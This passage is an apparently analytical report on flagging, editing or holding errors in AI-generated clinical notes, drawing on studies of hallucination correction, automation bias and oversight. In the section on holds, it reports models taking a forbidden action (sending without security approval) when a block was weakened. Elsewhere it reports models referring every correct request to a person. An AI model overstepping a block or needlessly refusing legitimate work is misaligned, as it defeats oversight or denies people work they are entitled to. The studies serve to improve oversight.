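The clinic's problem is closest to the one in *Hardening The Shell*, in which the company Tortus describes its own system for correcting AI-written clinical notes. Tortus argues that flags give busy clinicians extra work, and that finding a hallucination doesn't make a patient safer until somebody removes it. In its example, a patient takes paracetamol "when needed", but the note lists the dose as 500 mg twice daily.

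The system compares the note with the consultation and marks the exact words that have no support. Depending on the settings, it proposes deleting them or rewriting them to match what was said. It then runs the same checks on the proposed text and applies the change only if it passes.

Tortus tested the system in the background on more than 150,000 consultations whose notes contained detected hallucinations, while clinicians still received the uncorrected notes. The company reports that the system removed 92.7% of 193,410 detected hallucinations, including all of those in 81% of the notes. Across all its notes, the share with no detected hallucinations rose from 34% to 86%.

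These figures are not quite consistent. If 19% of 150,000 notes still had an unsupported claim, at least 28,500 such claims remained, but a 92.7% reduction would leave only about 14,100. Tortus does not explain the difference. Even the lower of the two success rates would be far higher than the repair rates in the self-correction study, as expected when the editor has the source and can delete a claim.

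Deletion can remove information a doctor needs, although Tortus describes it as free of any risk of new errors because the system writes nothing new. If the system deleted the whole sentence about paracetamol, the next doctor would not know that the patient takes it, and a check for unsupported claims would not detect the omission.

The second check is also less independent than it looks, because it repeats the method that found the supposed error. If the checker misses the doctor's later decision to raise the dose, as in the earlier example, it changes the correct 5 mg to 2.5 mg, then finds the same outdated sentence again and approves the edit. Tortus lists mistakes about time and contradictions within a note among the errors it does not yet catch reliably. It would count this edit as a hallucination removed. The company does not report how many correct statements its system deleted or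 changed, so nobody can work out fb from its results.

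## What a flag should contain and how the next model treats it

A flag leaves a doubtful claim as it was and adds a record beside it. For the wrong dose in the clinic's medicines list, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "5 mg", in the apixaban entry |
| Reason | The transcript gives a different dose |
| Evidence consulted | The doctor's decision to keep apixaban at 2.5 mg twice a day; the checker read the whole transcript |
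| Confidence score | 0.05 that 5 mg is correct |
| Checker | Dose comparison program, version 4 |
| Suggested correction | "2.5 mg" |
| Review status | Open; the prescribing doctor has to resolve it |

A flag needs a reason even when it includes a score. As *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* points out, a score can show that an output is risky without showing why or what to do about it. A score of 0.05 might mean that the transcript gives a different dose, or that the recording was inaudible and somebody has to ask the doctor.

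The evidence field shows how much the checker examined. In the earlier example, the doctor first said 2.5 mg and then raised the dose to 5 mg. A reviewer who saw that the checker had read only the first half of the transcript would know to read the rest. Recording the checker's name and version lets the clinic find every flag raised by version 4 if that version turns out to confuse old doses with new ones.

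A silent edit from 5 mg to 2.5 mg would leave nobody able to restore the original value if the checker was wrong, or to count how often the outputs of the checker and the extraction model differ. An edit with a complete log would keep the same information as a flag. The two would then differ only when nobody reviews them, because the edited letter would contain 2.5 mg and the flagged letter would contain 5 mg with a mark.

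### How ocean scientists mark doubtful readings

Ocean science has an established system of this kind. The US Integrated Ocean Observing System publishes quality-control rules for sensor data under the name QARTOD. U.S. IOOS's *Manual for Real-Time Oceanographic Data Quality Control Flags* (2017) defines a flag as metadata that gives the result of one or more tests on a specific data point. It uses five codes:

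| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Passed the critical tests |
| 2 | Not tested, or quality unknown |
| 3 | Suspect, or of high interest |
| 4 | Failed one or more critical tests |
| 9 | Missing |

Code 3 covers two cases because an odd reading may be the most valuable one. The manual's example is a summer thunderstorm that pushes wind speeds outside the expected range. A program that deleted those readings would destroy the record of the storm. Without flags, a deleted reading can also look like a gap in the data. Similarly, if a checker deletes a medicine from a clinical note without flagging it, the medicine can look as if it was never recorded.

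U.S. IOOS's *Manual for Real-Time Oceanographic Data Quality Control Flags (version 1.2)* (2020) states that the purpose of flagging is to control how people and software later use the data. Its sample data file stores salinity readings in one variable and their flag codes in another, so a program can skip bad readings without changing them. Some programmes also keep earlier versions of the data. CRITFC's *Levels of Data Processing Available via the Data Explorer*, from a river and coastal programme, lists raw data as a separate level beside preliminary and verified data.

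People still review the automated results. OOI's *Quality Control* describes how an ocean sensor network gives each data point one of the five codes. OOI also requires manual checks on the automated procedures. CMAR's *QC Overview*, from a Canadian coastal programme, advises users to inspect "suspect or of interest" records before deciding whether to discard them.

The difference between codes 1 and 2 matters for text too. If the clinic marks only doubtful doses, an unmarked dose may have passed the check or never been checked. QARTOD discourages code 2 because its rules require a quality descriptor for every real-time observation.

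The comparison is limited because a salinity reading stays the same number from file to file, while a language model rewrites what it receives. If the summary turns "apixaban 5 mg" into "full-dose apixaban", a flag tied to the characters "5 mg" no longer matches any text. The flag therefore needs to be attached to the claim itself, for example through an identifier for the apixaban entry that is kept in every later document.

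### Warnings that disappear in rewriting

The easiest way to flag the dose is to write "apixaban 5 mg (dose uncertain)" in the list. Every later model then has to copy the warning along with the dose.

Du, Lu and Qu (*Possible or Definite?*, 2026) tested whether models preserve such wording. They collected 1,200 hospital documents containing 9,184 findings whose wording showed how certain the writer was, such as "possible pneumonia". Three models summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient. In half the runs, the instructions told the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The table gives the range across the three models, and the last two columns count only findings that the new text still mentioned.

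| Task | Findings still mentioned | Original certainty kept | Turned into a definite statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for a clinician | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| The same, told to keep uncertainty | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Rewrite for the patient | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| The same, told to keep uncertainty | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

The models rarely made a finding sound less certain than the original. The instruction helped, but about a quarter or more of the remaining findings still became definite. About a third of the phrases counted in these rates are plain denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", rather than doubts. A program extracted the phrases, and reviewers judged only 82% of its extractions correct.

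The models seem better at classifying the phrases by certainty than at preserving them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time.

A tight word limit makes the loss worse. When Wang and colleagues tested 25-word handovers, 25% to 39% of the phrases that restricted or qualified a fact disappeared entirely. Labelling the phrases as instructions instead of context made little difference. Models also rarely add a missing warning. When the source contained no restriction on a private fact, they added one in only three of 40 handovers.

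Stored memories can also omit uncertainty. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two memory products conversations that mentioned a colleague's promotion to administrator but not the later loss of those rights. Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact, with no sign that it might be out of date. A model that relied on the stored entry then wrongly granted access in 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other. When the same conversation included the correction, both products updated the entry and the model never wrongly granted access. Each condition had only four conversations.

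### Keeping the flag outside the text

A pipeline can avoid much of this loss by sending the flag in separate fields. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) took claims that fact-checkers could neither confirm nor refute and passed each through five models in a row. Each model received either the previous summary alone or the summary with a record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history.

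| After five steps | Summary only | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, one model used throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Same meaning, five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Unsupported additions, one model used throughout | 31% | 2% |
| Unsupported additions, five different models | 59% | 3% |

The record may not account for the whole effect. Models that received it also had to return the claim in a separate field, which may have encouraged them to copy it, and Cao and Dou did not test the parts separately. The models were also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. The system neither checks claims nor stops them, so an unsupported claim is still unsupported even when its meaning is preserved.

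The models didn't always return the record intact. In the mixed chain, the fourth model preserved all of it in 64.6% of cases. When one model did all five steps, each step preserved the full record in 84% to 94% of cases. If losses were independent and no later step restored what was lost, about 60% of the records would still be intact after all five steps.

A program can carry the record without loss, as with the verdicts in *LaunderBench*. The model gets a copy to read, and the program attaches the original to whatever the model writes.

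The program should also make the correction, since the agents in the finance pipeline often removed a wrong number without restoring the right one. Once the doctor approves 2.5 mg, the program can enter it in the list and regenerate the summary and the letter.

### Models check warnings but trust assurances

A flag that reaches the next model may still have no effect, or the model may follow it when it is wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied how models that audit code treat another tool's findings. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations on 916 pairs of functions, each made up of a version with a security flaw and a version in which developers had fixed it.

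A program analysed each function and wrote notes for the model, for example about which checks protect a risky operation. In some audits, Liu and Gao replaced these with false notes. A false assurance claimed that a missing check was present, and a false alarm claimed that an existing check was missing. The model always had the code and could have refuted either one. These are the results for one model, deepseek-chat:

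| Notes about the relevant operation | Flawed functions detected | Fixed functions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| True | 75% | 67% |
| False assurance | 64% | Not tested |
| False alarm | Not tested | 79% |

The false alarm improved the result because it prompted the model to look for the check and find it, while an assurance gave it a reason to stop looking. In later tests, four of seven models detected significantly fewer flaws after false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. True notes added only about two points to accuracy when the models saw all of them.

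When asked in a separate request to check each note, deepseek-chat rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, but also 45% of the true warnings. A model with permission to close flags might therefore dismiss many correct ones. It would be safer to let the model add evidence to a flag and have a person decide whether to close it.

For the clinic, this suggests that a false flag does little harm if the next model can consult the transcript. Without the transcript, the model can only accept the flag or ignore it. A "checked" mark on a wrong dose is more dangerous because it may end the search for errors. The mark should specify what was checked, since "the dose is a number" deserves much less trust than "the dose matches the transcript".

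Liu and Gao also tried to make the models more sceptical. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points on the first set of functions, but on a new set the gain was about 7 points and could have been due to chance. Printing the contradicting line of code beside a false assurance did not help.

A separate step that checked every note and labelled the refuted ones worked better. On new functions with false assurances, it raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66%. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and may have been due to chance. In earlier tests on deepseek-chat, showing the refuted notes gained 13 points and removing them gained 6. These earlier results favour flagging over deletion, although the final test did not include the version that removed notes.

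All the models came from four Chinese companies, so the results may not carry over to those from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### Vague warnings and blanket distrust

The wording of a flag affects whether a model acts on it. Wang and colleagues gave models a private fact marked in one of five ways and counted how often the fact appeared in text for people who should not see it. Each count is out of 48 tests.

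| Mark on the private fact | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| "X is confidential" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose X" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The mark helped most when it referred to a specific action. A false dose is a different problem from a leaked secret, but a flag like "verify as appropriate" would probably be as weak as "use discretion".

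Kwon tested warnings about factual errors. Models had to approve or refuse expenses using a stored budget that was too high. The stored figure had no mark, a label saying it was unverified, or an instruction not to trust it. The table shows the share of wrong decisions in this small set of invented cases:

| Model | No mark | "Unverified" label | Told not to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 6% | 0% |
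| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 19% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% | 34% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66% | 63% | 0% |

The label had almost no effect on two of the models. The instruction worked on all five, but in a similar test about access rights, it made every model refer every request to a person even though the stored entry was correct. A strong warning attached to a correct dose could stop the clinic's work in the same way.

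The three models tested did much better when they could compare the stored access rights with a second source, a directory. All three refused the requests they should have and granted the legitimate ones, without referring any to a person. The directory was always right, which may not be true of a real second source.

Wrong entries in a separate field can also mislead a model, and the harm grows with their number. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 5% of the entries in their list of who could see private information, there were two or three leaks in 48 tests, compared with 11 to 15 when they corrupted 30%.

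### Holds that software enforces

For an error as serious as a doubled dose, the program that sends letters can check the flag's status and send nothing while a dose flag is open. The clinic then doesn't have to rely on a model to act on the flag, because even if the letter model still writes "5 mg", the letter won't be sent.

Sun and colleagues studied what happens when a block exists only in a handover. In one task, a model had to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but the required security approval was missing. Some handovers mentioned the approval but called it a formality. A complete block had a stop label, the missing condition, the person responsible and a safe alternative. The researchers ran each of 64 handovers through two setups, restoring parts of the block or changing the acting model's instructions.

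| What the acting model received | Recognised the block | Took the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Original handover | 6% | 85% |
| Complete block restored | 99% | 0% |
| Everything restored except the stop label | 41% | 7% |
| Everything restored except one of the other parts | 91–92% | 0% |
| Original handover and a prompt to check authorisation | 77% | 2% |
| Original handover and the result of a permission lookup | 83% | 0% |

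In a related test with new handovers, adding only the stop label cut forbidden actions from 81% to 0%, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73%. This is partly due to the setup, because the acting model was instructed to obey an explicit block and treat caveats as optional. Still, many real pipelines give their models similar rules, and a model could easily treat a flag as a caveat if it explains the doubt without stating its consequence.

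The flag should also name who has to resolve it. In the main experiment, models took the forbidden action in 61% of cases when the handover left the approval for someone later to resolve, the highest rate of any kind of weakened handover.

The last two rows of the table show that a check just before the action can prevent harm without repairing the handover. Anyone who later reused the handover would find the same weakened warning. The clinic therefore needs both the hold and an intact flag, because another model may use the medicines list for something other than the letter.

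The permission lookup in these tests was text that the model read, so the model could have ignored it. A hold in the sending program doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it works only if the program can identify which documents the flag affects. QARTOD's optional summary flag gives a record the worst code from any of its tests, and a letter could likewise take the worst status of any claim it uses. The clinic's follow-up schedule never mentions the dose, so the program can hold the schedule only if the pipeline records that it relied on the apixaban entry.

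A hold also needs a way to end. The doctor could confirm 5 mg or approve 2.5 mg, or the clinic could send the letter with the dose marked "to be confirmed" if the rest is urgent. A hold can't stop errors the checker missed. In the earlier batch of doses, about three in four held entries would be correct, which gives busy staff a reason to close flags without reading them.

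## How people respond to flags

A flag on the apixaban dose helps the patient only if someone reads it and looks up what the doctor decided. Knowing how many errors people catch without flags helps us judge what flags add.

### What doctors miss without flags

In 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary-care doctors review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The doctors could edit each draft before sending it. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

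According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Even so, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

Many of the doctors who missed an error had edited the draft. Between 35% and 45% of all the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited, so at least another 20% must have changed something else and left the error in. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real hospital pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. That may make practice safer than the simulation, but clinicians can edit a draft without checking it for errors.

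The simulation also had an unusually high rate of serious errors, at 22% of drafts. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. If so, errors that occur in one draft in a hundred could be even easier to miss.

### Automation bias in trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

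Doctors given error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

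Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
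|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. They made these errors even though they could see the whole mammogram. Similarly, the clinic's reviewer may still trust the letter over the transcript when given both.

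The same bias has led to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of heart recordings in which clinicians accepted a program's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and in 10%, patients received unnecessary blood thinners and heart-rhythm drugs. The clinic's letter contains the same diagnosis without support, and a reader could easily accept it because it fits the prescription.

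The format of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats for a model's explanation. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that 101 radiologists each reviewed 20 real cases in this experiment. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

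### Traffic lights on a model's advice

One trial has tested flags on doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colour-coded (traffic-light) accuracy rating averaged from the ratings of three models from different families.

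The doctors with the ratings scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half the loss in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and can't be compared closely. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small. The doctors also received the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it is unclear whether the flags on individual cases would have worked alone.

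The planted errors may have made the ratings look more reliable than they would be in practice. The three models can probably detect a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

### Marks in search answers and computer code

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people had to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. For one car, the model often gave the space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that comparison, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine chose correctly, but only 47% of those using a model-based search tool did. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

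In a second experiment, 120 new participants all used a model-based tool. Some saw a red mark on every measurement with a token probability of 50% or less, and others also saw green marks on the rest. When the model's first answer was likely to be wrong, 26% of people who saw no marks chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colors.

The marks worked mainly by prompting people to check further. Among people who had asked for the whole comparison in one query, 15 of 31 with marks followed up on the difficult question, compared with 2 of 19 without. The extra queries took some time. On an easier question that the model answered correctly, 5 of 24 people with marks followed up, so some of the checking was unnecessary. Accuracy on the easier questions stayed about the same.

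This experiment tested the marks under nearly ideal conditions. The researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult question, so anyone who responded to a red mark by asking again would get the right figures. In the clinic, the reader would have to open the transcript and find the doctor's decision, and the flag might be a false alarm.

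Marks based on token probability did not help programmers. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues had 30 programmers correct AI-written code in at most ten minutes per task. Each programmer worked once without marks, once with marks on the least probable words and symbols, and once with marks on the ones other programmers had changed most often.

| | No marks | Low probability marked | Likely edits marked |
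|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Marked code changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Unmarked code changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |

The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Programmers worked faster when the code they were likely to edit was marked than when low-probability code was marked. They were probably also faster than with no marks, though the time limit makes the size of the gain uncertain.

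One kind of mark shows where the model gave its output a low probability, and the other shows where people are likely to edit. A model may give a function's name a low probability only because many names would do, so a mark there points the programmer to code that works. Spatharioti and colleagues marked only measurements, where a low probability is more likely to mean doubt about a fact. The marks on likely edits had a large advantage because they were based on corrections people had already made to the same code, and no checker has that information about a new patient's letter.

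### How much a flag should explain

In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested whether richer flags work better. Twelve people used model-written texts to answer questions about a fictional company, and could open the source documents with one click. The researchers had planted errors in 63 of the 100 texts, and GPT-5 flagged sentences as possible errors.

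| Marks on the text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspected errors | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported claims | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of mark clearly improved accuracy, but the differences among them could be due to chance. Participants still tended to rank the versions with more information as more useful, so their preference would be a poor guide to which version catches more errors.

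Explanations may discourage people from looking at the source. Participants opened the documents 12.3 times per 20 texts with two colours, and 9.1 times with two colours and explanations. The evidence for this difference is weak, but several participants said the explanations saved effort or let them answer at once. Among texts finished in time, people took about 11% longer with two colours than with one, and explanations did not clearly add to the time.

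In the clinic, a flag could link to the doctor's words in the transcript instead of giving a paragraph of explanation written by the checker. The checker is also a model, so its explanation can be wrong, and the reader may accept it without opening the transcript.

Kamei and colleagues also gave the participants texts with deliberately wrong marks. Accuracy was 78.6% on these texts and 90.0% on texts with ordinary marks. The texts differed and everyone did the part with wrong marks last, so the marks may not explain the whole gap. If they do, unreliable marks would cancel most of the benefit of having marks.

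Accurate highlights don't guarantee much improvement. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 42 professional translators corrected machine translations in which errors were highlighted in several ways. The effects of human-made and automatic highlights differed only modestly. The subject of the text, the language and the translator's speed mattered more.

Marks can also make people reject good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions and photographs of jars of beans to count, along with advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong. They compared a general warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left out the final answer. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but generally on right advice too. Highlighting had the least effect. One reason may be that participants had nothing to look up and could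 not confirm a marked bean count from the photograph, whereas Kamei and colleagues' participants could open the source.

### Trusting what has no warning

Some systems mark the evidence for an answer instead of the doubtful parts, which can make wrong answers more convincing. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), 63 students judged whether models' answers were correct. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw coloured links between facts in the question and the places where the answer used them, and the other saw the same answers without colours.

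| | No colours | Evidence coloured |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 62 | 47 |
| Right answers recognised | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 72% | 55% |

With the colours, people took a quarter less time, but their error detection fell by 17 points. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so the colours should still improve people's accuracy overall. By their figures, accuracy improves when more than about 75% of the answers are right.

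However, overall accuracy can improve even when people accept more wrong answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the colours would raise the share of correct judgements from 78% to 83%, but people would accept about 23 wrong answers instead of 14. In a medicines list, those nine extra errors could matter far more than the time saved. The clinic would face this risk if it put a green tick beside every claim its checker had matched to the transcript.

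It is less clear whether warnings make people trust everything that has no warning. In a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, programmers changed 13% of the unmarked code when marks showed likely edits, compared with 21% of all the code when there were no marks. But good marks leave fewer errors in the unmarked code, so one would expect fewer edits there anyway. In one task, the marks did not cover a change needed to handle an unusual input. Three of the nine programmers with these marks missed the change, as did two of the eleven without marks, but these numbers are far too small to show an effect.

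Even if readers ignored all unmarked text, flags could still help. Let m be the share of marked errors that a reader corrects and u the share of unmarked errors. With a checker that has 80% recall,

share of all errors corrected = 0.8m + 0.2u

With no flags, the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study corrected about a third of the errors. If readers stop looking at unmarked text, u is 0, and flags do better than no flags only when readers correct more than about 42% of the marked errors (m > 33.4/80). If readers still correct a third of the unmarked errors, m only has to exceed a third. These thresholds are rough because the doctors' task differed from the clinic's, but they show how much the benefit of flags depends on readers continuing to act on them.

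### Rare errors and alert fatigue

Readers have less reason to act on flags when most of them are wrong. If a share π of claims is wrong, and the checker has recall r and false-alarm rate f, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% to 1,000 claims.

| Claims that are wrong | Errors flagged | Correct claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
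| 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 50 | 2% |

When the writing model's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the number of flags the reader has to check falls from about 88 to 58, but only eight of those 58 concern real errors. A better writing model therefore makes each flag less likely to be correct unless the checker also improves. To keep half the flags correct at an error rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%.

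The marking experiments mostly avoided this problem because their texts contained many errors. In Kamei and colleagues' test, 104 of 605 sentences were wrong. GPT-5 marked all 104, along with 19 correct sentences, for a precision of 85%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate on text where 1% of sentences are wrong, its precision would be about 21%. Marks might help participants much less on such text.

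Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after too many have proved wrong or unimportant. Prescribing software is a well-known cause because it often shows doctors warnings about drug interactions that they already know about or consider minor. Language models could add to these warnings, and in the prescription review described earlier, many of the model's flags were hallucinations. A doctor who gets used to dismissing flags quickly may also dismiss one about a doubled dose.

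Following every warning isn't safe either. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which incorrect alerts in electronic prescribing led to more prescribing errors overall. A mistaken flag on a correct 5 mg dose could also cause an error if a busy doctor accepts the suggested 2.5 mg. The flag leaves the original wording in place, but that protects the patient only if the doctor checks both doses against the evidence.

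The experiments were too short to show much about how quickly fatigue would set in. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had six cases, the participants in Spatharioti and colleagues' study had three questions, and those in Kamei and colleagues' study worked for at most eight hours. Someone who sees flags for one day in a study may give them more attention than a doctor who has seen them every day for a year. A clinic would need to track how often staff open the transcript after a flag, and whether that rate falls over time.

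### Knowing about the problem

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mainly in Germany and Switzerland, using open questions. Of the 187 who used language models, 82% knew about hallucinations and 68% said they had encountered one. About half said that such experiences had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a large loss. Some said they trusted a model less when more was at stake. These are self-reports, so they leave out hallucinations that people didn't notice.

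A study of brain activity suggests why a general intention to be careful may not be enough. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical signals from the brains of 27 people as they judged whether sentences matched a picture. The participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. When they recognised a hallucination, the false word produced stronger signals linked to attention within about a fifth of a second, and these early signals were weaker when they missed one.

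The recordings can't show whether people missed the errors because they were paying less attention or because those errors were less noticeable. Either way, the readers had no internal signal to look more closely. A flag could provide an external one, but the study did not test flags, and its participants read sentences one word at a time, which is unlike reading a letter.

### The legal duty of human oversight

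The EU's AI Act treats automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, as a design problem as well as a personal failing. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them to stay aware of this tendency in themselves.

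Under the Act, passed in 2024, the duties for most high-risk systems were set to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A clinic should therefore confirm the date in the current law, and whether its system counts as high-risk, since a tool that only drafts letters may not.

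Awareness alone would be a weak way to meet the duty in Article 14, because wrong advice misled the doctors in the 2025 trial despite their training. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that a human overseer must catch. A clinic could measure that share by planting known errors in practice letters, with and without flags, and counting how many its doctors correct.

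## Choosing whether to pass, flag, edit or stop

If a clinic knows roughly how often its checker, editor and reviewers make mistakes, it can compare the four actions. For example, if 10 of 200 claims are wrong, a checker with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate will mark, on average, 8 of the wrong claims and 9.5 of the 190 correct ones, or 17.5 in total. These inputs and the success rates in the table are illustrative.

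| Action | What happens to the marked claims | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Nothing | 10 |
| Edit | 70% of the wrong ones become right, and half of the correct ones become wrong | 9.15 |
| Edit | 70% of the wrong ones become right, and 5% of the correct ones become wrong | 4.9 |
| Flag | A reviewer fixes half of the wrong ones | 6 |
| Flag | A reviewer fixes 90% of the wrong ones | 2.8 |
| Stop | None of them goes out | 2 |

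The careless editor fixes 5.6 errors but creates 4.75, so it does little better than doing nothing. The careful editor does better than the inattentive reviewer. A reviewer does better than the careful editor only if they fix more than 64% of the flagged errors.

The flagging rows assume that the reviewer never makes a correct claim wrong. If the reviewer did this to 10% of the flagged correct claims, the attentive reviewer's total would rise from 2.8 to about 3.8. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, lists this false-correction rate among the figures that a test of human review should report.

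Stopping leaves the fewest errors but withholds 9.5 correct claims. If the 200 claims come from 20 letters of 10 claims each, and the marks are independent, about 12 of the 20 letters will have at least one mark and be held.

### How much confidence is enough

With a calibrated confidence score, the clinic can decide claim by claim which ones need a reviewer. Let p be the chance that a claim is correct. Releasing it without review costs (1 − p) × (cost of an error) on average. Reviewing it costs only the reviewer's time, provided that the reviewer is always right. Releasing is therefore at least as cheap when

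p ≥ 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs 20 and an error costs 1,000, the threshold for passing an output without review is a 0.98 probability that it is correct. The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter as long as it is on the right side of the threshold. For example, a clinic would pass a dose without review whether the probability that it is correct is 0.985 or 0.999.

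Now suppose the model gives 0.98 confidence to claims that are right only 85% of the time. The clinic expects each release to cost 20, but the average is 150. Over 100 such claims, it pays 15,000 for errors when it could have paid 2,000 for reviews. Underconfidence costs much less here. If claims that are right 99.5% of the time score 0.97, the clinic pays 20 to review each one, when releasing it would have cost 5 on average.

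In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested whether models apply such a threshold by themselves. Eight models made predictions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, then chose whether to act on each prediction or refer it to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would refer half of its cases. That figure was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, both from OpenAI. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case.

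GPT-5-mini made the choice that minimised penalties 65% of the time, which rose to 87% when it was told that an error carried four times the penalty of a referral and was allowed to reason more. Training a small Qwen model to write out the calculation raised its share of such choices to almost 100%, but the share fell to about 84% when the prompt left out the accuracy figure. A program that has the accuracy and the two penalties can make the comparison, so there is little reason to leave the decision to the model.

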